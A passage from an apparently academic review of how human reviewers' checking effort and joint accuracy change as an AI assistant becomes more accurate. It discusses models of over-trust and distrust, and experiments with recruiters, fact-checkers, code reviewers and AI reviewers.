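Team accuracy also falls in the second column, where beliefs are correct. The best review time satisfies

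q·exp(−e) = 1/(e + t₀ + 1),

and the left-hand side is the share of projects that fail. As the AI improves, e falls and the share rises, until the worker stops reviewing. A better AI makes the next project more likely to succeed, so each minute of review means giving up more. The well-informed worker accepts a higher failure rate in return for more successes. The over-trusting worker can end up with a higher failure rate and fewer successes.

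The loss of output requires a large misjudgment and a poor AI. In this example, output falls as the AI improves only if γ is above about 1.5, and it drops below the no-AI level only if γ is above about 1.9. With γ = 2, output is lowest when the AI fails 45% of the time. For the lowest point to be at a 10% failure rate, setting up a project would have to take 99 times as long as an average repair.

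### When distrust helps

The worker in the table who underestimates the AI has the lowest failure rate. Dell'Acqua proves a stronger claim, that distrusting the AI never makes the team less accurate if the recruiter can, with effort, find out for certain whether a candidate is good. A recruiter who underrates the AI's precision checks some candidates they would otherwise have accepted or rejected on its advice. Because a check always gives the right answer, extra checks can only remove errors.

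Dell'Acqua notes that this assumption excludes cases where the AI is more accurate than the person. To see how much this matters, take the earlier version in which half of the candidates are good and a check costs 0.2, with an AI that is right 96.9% of the time.

| Recruiter thinks the AI is right | Team accuracy, perfect check | Team accuracy, check right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 96.9% (correct) | 98.8% | 98.3% |
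| 75% | 99.97% | 98.7% |
| 64.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 95.0% |

When the recruiter's check is imperfect, some distrust still helps, because they check more of the answers on which the AI is less reliable than the recruiter. If they distrust the AI too much, they start to replace answers that are almost certainly right with their own less reliable judgment. A recruiter who considers the AI worthless checks every candidate and is right 95% of the time, which is less often than the AI alone.

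Distrust can lower team accuracy even when checks are perfect. In the earlier case where only one candidate in ten is good, a recruiter who wrongly thinks the AI is worthless rejects everyone without checking. If the AI is actually right 87.5% of the time, this lowers team accuracy from 97.6% to 90%. The theorem therefore also requires that the recruiter would check everyone without the AI.

Distrust can also offset a poor incentive. The reviewer's effort depends only on the product q̂L, so someone who bears a tenth of the loss from an error, but thinks errors are ten times as common as they are, checks as much as the organisation would like. Qi and Wang find something similar for a firm that pays for the AI's use on each project. Workers ignore that expense and review less than the firm wants, so correcting their mild distrust can reduce the firm's profit.

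### Learning only from the errors one catches

Over-trust could grow because reviewers don't see the errors they miss. Suppose a constant-hazard reviewer takes the share of outputs in which they catch an error to be the AI's error rate, so that q̂ = qd. Their checking time leaves a share q†/q̂ of the errors undetected. Putting the two together gives

d(1 − d) = q†/q.

In Lijo's example, when the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, this reviewer catches 96% of its errors and the team is wrong in 0.89% of cases. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer catches 78% of its errors and the team is wrong in 1.1%. When the AI is wrong in 3.4%, the reviewer catches half of its errors and the team is wrong in 1.7%.

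Below that point, the equation has no solution, because d(1 − d) can't exceed one quarter. With a shorter check, the reviewer finds fewer errors, lowers their estimate, and makes the next check even shorter. Eventually they stop checking, and the team error rate jumps to 3.4%. A reviewer with correct beliefs would have kept it at 0.85% throughout. A reviewer who has stopped checking finds no errors, so they won't learn that they should start again unless they hear about the consequences of a missed error.

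Careful records would prevent this, but they take a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would need 352 thoroughly checked drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is at or below the threshold of 0.85%. By then, the organisation may have replaced the AI. Qi and Wang say misjudgments persist partly because new models appear frequently and partly because an AI's ability varies greatly from task to task.

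### Does trust outrun accuracy?

People may overestimate a better AI because they generalise too far from its successes. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user impressed by the second model might give it all three kinds of problem. If there are equally many of each, it gets 67% of them right, while the weaker model, used only for arithmetic, gets 100% right.

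To measure such beliefs, they showed people a language model's answer to one question and asked how likely the model was to get another question right. They used about 19,000 of these judgments to train a program that predicts how people's beliefs change, then simulated people's trust in eight models. When wrong and right answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When the simulated user needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how strongly people doubt the answers a model gets wrong. The gap is small and the beliefs are simulated from a single observed answer, so this is only weak evidence that trust grows faster than accuracy.

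Evidence from repeated use suggests the opposite. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, people learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would require. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67% of the estimates didn't change at all after feedback, while the rest moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule would require. Reviewers who behaved this way would underrate a newly improved AI for a while and check it for longer than necessary.

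The same experiment also suggests how people could come to trust an AI more on a task it hasn't improved at. When people's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Suppose the AI gets better at grammar but not at travel planning, and a reviewer who would have expected errors in 10% of travel plans now expects them in 6% or 7%. With a constant hazard rate, the reviewer would let through 1.4 to 1.7 times as many errors in travel plans until they corrected their estimate from experience.

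Without feedback, people's trust in an AI may not depend on its accuracy at all. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that had always been right or always been wrong in earlier conversations. People who learned the correct answer each time followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who didn't learn the answers followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If a reviewer's trust doesn't depend on accuracy, they may check far too little, but they won't check even less when the AI improves, so the team gets the full benefit of the improvement.

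Experts may trust an AI too little at first. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's advice less weight than it deserved. In the paper's own experiment, 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, and then saw an AI's opinion. Participants revised their judgments in the same general pattern whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was, so telling reviewers an AI's error rate may not be enough to correct their behaviour.

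Records of real code reviews show that reviewers scrutinize AI-written code less over time, but the records don't show whether this is justified. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half, and they left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

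Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because well-calibrated reviewers would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. In the models of checking, however, a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer also checks less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The AI agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't compare the growth in trust with the growth in accuracy.

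Not all users become less careful. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. Some said they checked facts much less than they had six months earlier, while others said they now spent more time on verification. Among those who answered both surveys, work shifted towards verification overall.

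## Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

Experiments mostly confirm that people spend less effort on a case when the AI is more likely to be right. They provide much less evidence that people suddenly stop checking at some error rate, as the fixed-price model predicts, or that the reduced effort makes the team less accurate. The field experiment best known for finding such a loss compared two imperfect AIs. Recruiters with the better one were correct one percentage point less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

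### Time and attention

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software job. They decided whether each candidate was good enough at maths to interview, and could click buttons to reveal sections of the résumé. The résumés came from the records of people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

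Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For recruiters with an AI, each figure is the average without an AI plus the estimated effect of having that AI.

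| | No AI | AI right 75% | AI right 85% | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each résumé than those with the 75% AI, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The number of clicks hardly differed (p = 0.29, or 0.49 with more control variables). Recruiters with the 75% AI therefore opened about as many sections as the others but spent longer on them, perhaps because they were comparing the résumé with a recommendation they only partly trusted.

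Recruiters with the mediocre AI also spent half as long again on the whole task as recruiters with no AI, which the theory doesn't explain. In Dell'Acqua's own model, the recruiter makes the most effort when the AI is worthless. In the earlier model where people can also do a task by hand, checking time rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate, but total human time only falls.

The instructions given to the recruiters differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that they described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that the percentages made no difference and that any effect came from the wording. He still expects the results on time and effort to hold up better than those on accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated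 the experiment with the same wording for both AIs.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead varied the AI's reliability from case to case. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a better chance of winning $20 if their probability estimates were accurate. Before answering, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely were true. The AI's answer was therefore right half the time when its estimate was 50%, and nine times in ten when its estimate was 90% or 10%.

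People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. In a second stage with 2,000 other people, Agarwal and colleagues compared statements shown with and without the AI's estimate. Seeing an estimate above 75% reduced the time spent by 7.0 seconds and the use of outside sources by 10.6 percentage points. Seeing an estimate between 25% and 75% reduced time by only 1.0 seconds and the use of outside sources by only 2.9 points.

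AI reviewers also checked more when errors were more common. When Lijo told them the true error rate, they looked up an average of about five more of a draft's nine figures for each tenfold rise in that rate.

Other studies measured how closely people followed an AI, which is only indirect evidence of whether they checked its answers. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), when an AI was very confident that someone was lying, people's judgments differed from its judgments by an average of 40 points if its accuracy was low and 26 points if its accuracy was high. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid less on harder trials, where it made more mistakes. But showing them its confidence on each trial didn't improve the team's performance.

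People may not react to an improvement that nobody tells them about. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared people whose aid became more reliable during the experiment with people whose aid became less reliable. It found no difference in trust between the groups (p = 0.82) and no change in trust over time. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but didn't follow later changes, even though people got immediate feedback. In the experiments where people did check the AI less, they had either read its accuracy in their instructions or seen its confidence beside each case.

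### Gradual decline or sudden stop

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters' average time fell by 11 seconds between the 75% accurate AI and the 85% accurate AI, but didn't fall further with the perfect AI. This could mean that recruiters stopped checking at some accuracy between 75% and 85%, or that their time declined steadily and levelled off before 85%.

Agarwal and colleagues had many more levels of reliability, but their curve of time against the AI's estimate averages over everyone. An average curve can slope gently even if each person stops abruptly, as in the earlier example of reviewers with different thresholds.

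For example, the average number of lookups by Lijo's AI reviewer rose steadily with the error rate, even though in nearly every review it looked up either everything or nothing.

At a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have been better than checking everything or nothing. Checking nothing loses an expected 30 minutes per draft and checking everything takes 27, but one lookup catches about a third of errors and brings the total down to about 23. The sudden switch may therefore come from the reviewer framing the choice as a full check or none. The experiment tested one model, with the time lost to checks and errors stated in the prompt, and involved no people.

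It isn't clear that people in the fact-checking experiment ever stopped looking for evidence. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was 50%. A rationally inattentive reviewer with that accuracy would stop looking once the AI alone was right more than 62% of the time. But participants still spent about 60% as long on statements the AI rated certain to be true as on those it rated 50%. Some of that time went to reading the statement and entering an answer, and the $20 lottery rewarded precise probabilities, so a few people may have stopped looking for evidence without a visible effect on the average.

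### What happens to team accuracy

Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for those with the better AI (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and had preregistered both measures. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after controlling for experience and initial accuracy). The experiment therefore gives only borderline evidence on the 10-point score that the better AI made the team less accurate, and no evidence of this in the share of right decisions.

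The estimated difference in correct decisions had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the better AI could have made recruiters anywhere from 2 points more accurate to 4 points less accurate. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more, and detecting a 1-point gap would take nearly twenty times as many recruiters. In the earlier worked example of Dell'Acqua's model, the gap between two such AIs was only 0.1 points.

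Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters, who were more willing to go against its advice. Among recruiters who described themselves as experienced, the weaker AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points and the better one by 1.0. Among the rest, the weaker AI raised them by 0.4 points and the better one by 2.5. But the less experienced group had only 49 people across four conditions, so its figures are very uncertain.

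We can use the share of recommendations that recruiters followed to estimate where their errors came from. If the two AIs were right exactly 75% and 85% of the time, the averages imply the following numbers per hundred résumés.

| | AI right 75% | AI right 85% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that recruiters accepted | 1 | 7 |
| Correct recommendations that they overrode | 23 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 25 | 26 |

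With the better AI, recruiters accepted about six more errors and made about five fewer mistaken overrides. The models of checking predict the increase in accepted errors. But the first column can't be quite right, because it implies that people who were right 72% of the time on their own spotted about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes. Small differences in the AI's accuracy on these résumés would change the split between accepted errors and mistaken overrides. Even so, most of the wrong decisions came from overriding good advice, which is the term (1 − q)f that many of the models leave out.

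The fact-checking experiment points the other way. The table gives Agarwal and colleagues' estimates from its first stage, in order of the AI's accuracy.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People became more accurate at every step, even though they put in less effort on statements where the AI was more confident. Their accuracy was a roughly convex function of the AI's estimate, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). A convex curve means that a more informative AI can't lower average accuracy, as in the rational-inattention model of a machine that reads part of the evidence.

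The effort people gave up had been producing little information, so losing it did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found out on their own. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered that rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated below 25%, by 0.3 points for those it rated above 75%, and by 0.1 points overall. This resembles the partial-checking model in which the hazard rate falls with effort, so people give up their least productive minutes first.

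In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict how people would do with other AIs.

| AI | AI alone | People who see its estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o, as used in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without web access | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% |

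Each percentage point of AI accuracy is predicted to add about 0.7 points to the team's accuracy. This assumes that people react to an estimate of 90% in the same way whichever AI it comes from. If people check a famous new model less at the same stated confidence, the team would do worse than the table shows. The AI's confident estimates in the original experiment, those above 68%, averaged only 81%, so the data are much weaker evidence about an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases.

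Earlier research on automation mostly found that a person and an aid perform better together when the aid is more reliable. Performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work in which people with highly reliable aids were faster and more accurate. It also cites other work suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time.

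Even if an experiment did find that a better AI lowered team accuracy, the cause could be overlap between what the AI and the person know, rather than reduced effort. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a model of this. Suppose there are three independent clues about a case. Clue A is right 80% of the time, and clues B and C are each right 70% of the time. A person who can see A and B works with a weak AI that reports C. By going with the majority, the person is right 82.6% of the time. A better AI reports A instead. The person already had that clue, so the best they can do is follow it and be right 80% of the time. Team accuracy has fallen by 2.6 percentage points even though the AI is ten points more accurate and the person's effort hasn't changed. The loss in accuracy can be larger if people mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

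### When the AI is worse than the reviewer thinks

The combined accuracy of the human and the AI fell much more in experiments that changed what the reviewer believed about the AI, or that made the AI worse without warning. These experiments show how much accuracy can fall when the reviewer doesn't check the AI's output, but not whether a real improvement in the AI would cause such a fall.

In one part of a 540-session experiment, Lijo gave AI reviewers 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers given the true error rate of 30% corrected all 12. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, reviewers looked up seven fewer lines on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews they looked up none. They missed nine wrong figures, which left errors in 22.5% of the final briefs. Under the time values set in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes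 per draft to errors.

A warning made little difference. Lijo told another set of reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs. The reviewer seems to have used the 3% figure in its calculation because it had no other.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI's help. For some of them, the AI began giving wrong answers without warning in the last round. Their accuracy then dropped to around 20% on questions where they hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. Those questions made up 45% of answers for short videos and 60% for long ones. Participants were slightly less confident when they hadn't watched the relevant part, but the AI's help made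 almost no difference to their confidence.

### The team and the AI alone

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters added almost nothing to the accuracy of the 75% AI and reduced the accuracy of the other two. The 85% AI was about ten percentage points more accurate alone than with a recruiter. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

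The comparison also limits what the experiment can show about checking. The models predict a large loss when a check is much more accurate than the AI, but recruiters without an AI were right 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. The best policy for such a recruiter may be to follow the AI, so "falling asleep" would have made the team with the 85% AI more accurate.

Fact-checkers who used an AI also did slightly worse than the AI alone. In the second stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people who judged every statement were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's estimate and 72.3% with it, while the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The best results came from letting the AI decide the statements for which its confidence was fairly high and leaving the rest to people, which raised accuracy to 74.7%. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements they judged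 added only another 0.2 points (p = 0.44).

People were less accurate than the confident AI because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's view of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists mentioned earlier judged their own ability well but gave an AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own limits but distrust outside advice.

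With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would have even less to add. The share of statements worth leaving to them falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. The AI may also be more accurate than its score of 86.4% indicates, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that Agarwal and colleagues examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Finding the threshold

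To find out whether people have a checking threshold, an experimenter would need to test many AI error rates close together, with each person working at several of them. Suppose a participant loses 3 points for each check and 60 for each missed error, so that the fixed-price rule puts the threshold at 5%. The experimenter could then present separate batches in which the AI is wrong in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 12% of cases, in random order and with descriptions that differ only in the error rate. People have a threshold if most of them check nearly everything at 6% and almost nothing at 4%, but not if each person checks a little less each time the error rate is lower.

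The experiment should also vary the penalty for a wrong answer. Doubling it to 120 points should lower the AI error rate at which people stop checking from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who stops at 5% whatever the penalty is following a habit rather than taking the penalty into account. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered for August to October 2026, sets the penalty at three levels in an object-counting task. A similar design with several AI error rates would provide the test described here.

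Existing work on pay suggests that people respond to such changes. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI that showed its confidence in four bands. A bonus for solving the low-confidence images independently reduced over-reliance and improved the team's results, but when the bonus applied to any image, some people pursued it in ways that lowered accuracy. Four bands are too few to locate a threshold, but the method could use more.

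Thresholds probably differ between people, which is another reason to look at individual choices. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of an AI's suggestions, the burden of the task and the pay. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the AI's suggestions.

Measuring the team's accuracy takes far more data than measuring its effort. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a thousand outputs give a thousand decisions about whether to check but only 20 errors to catch or miss. Lijo avoided this problem by measuring detection separately, with a fixed number of lookups and many planted errors. With human reviewers, the planted errors would have to be as rare as the real ones, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). The experiment would therefore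 still need many outputs.

Finally, measuring a reviewer's time and clicks is a poor substitute for recording what the reviewer examined. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An experimenter who logged only their activity would have concluded that they were checking carefully. They were also about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.
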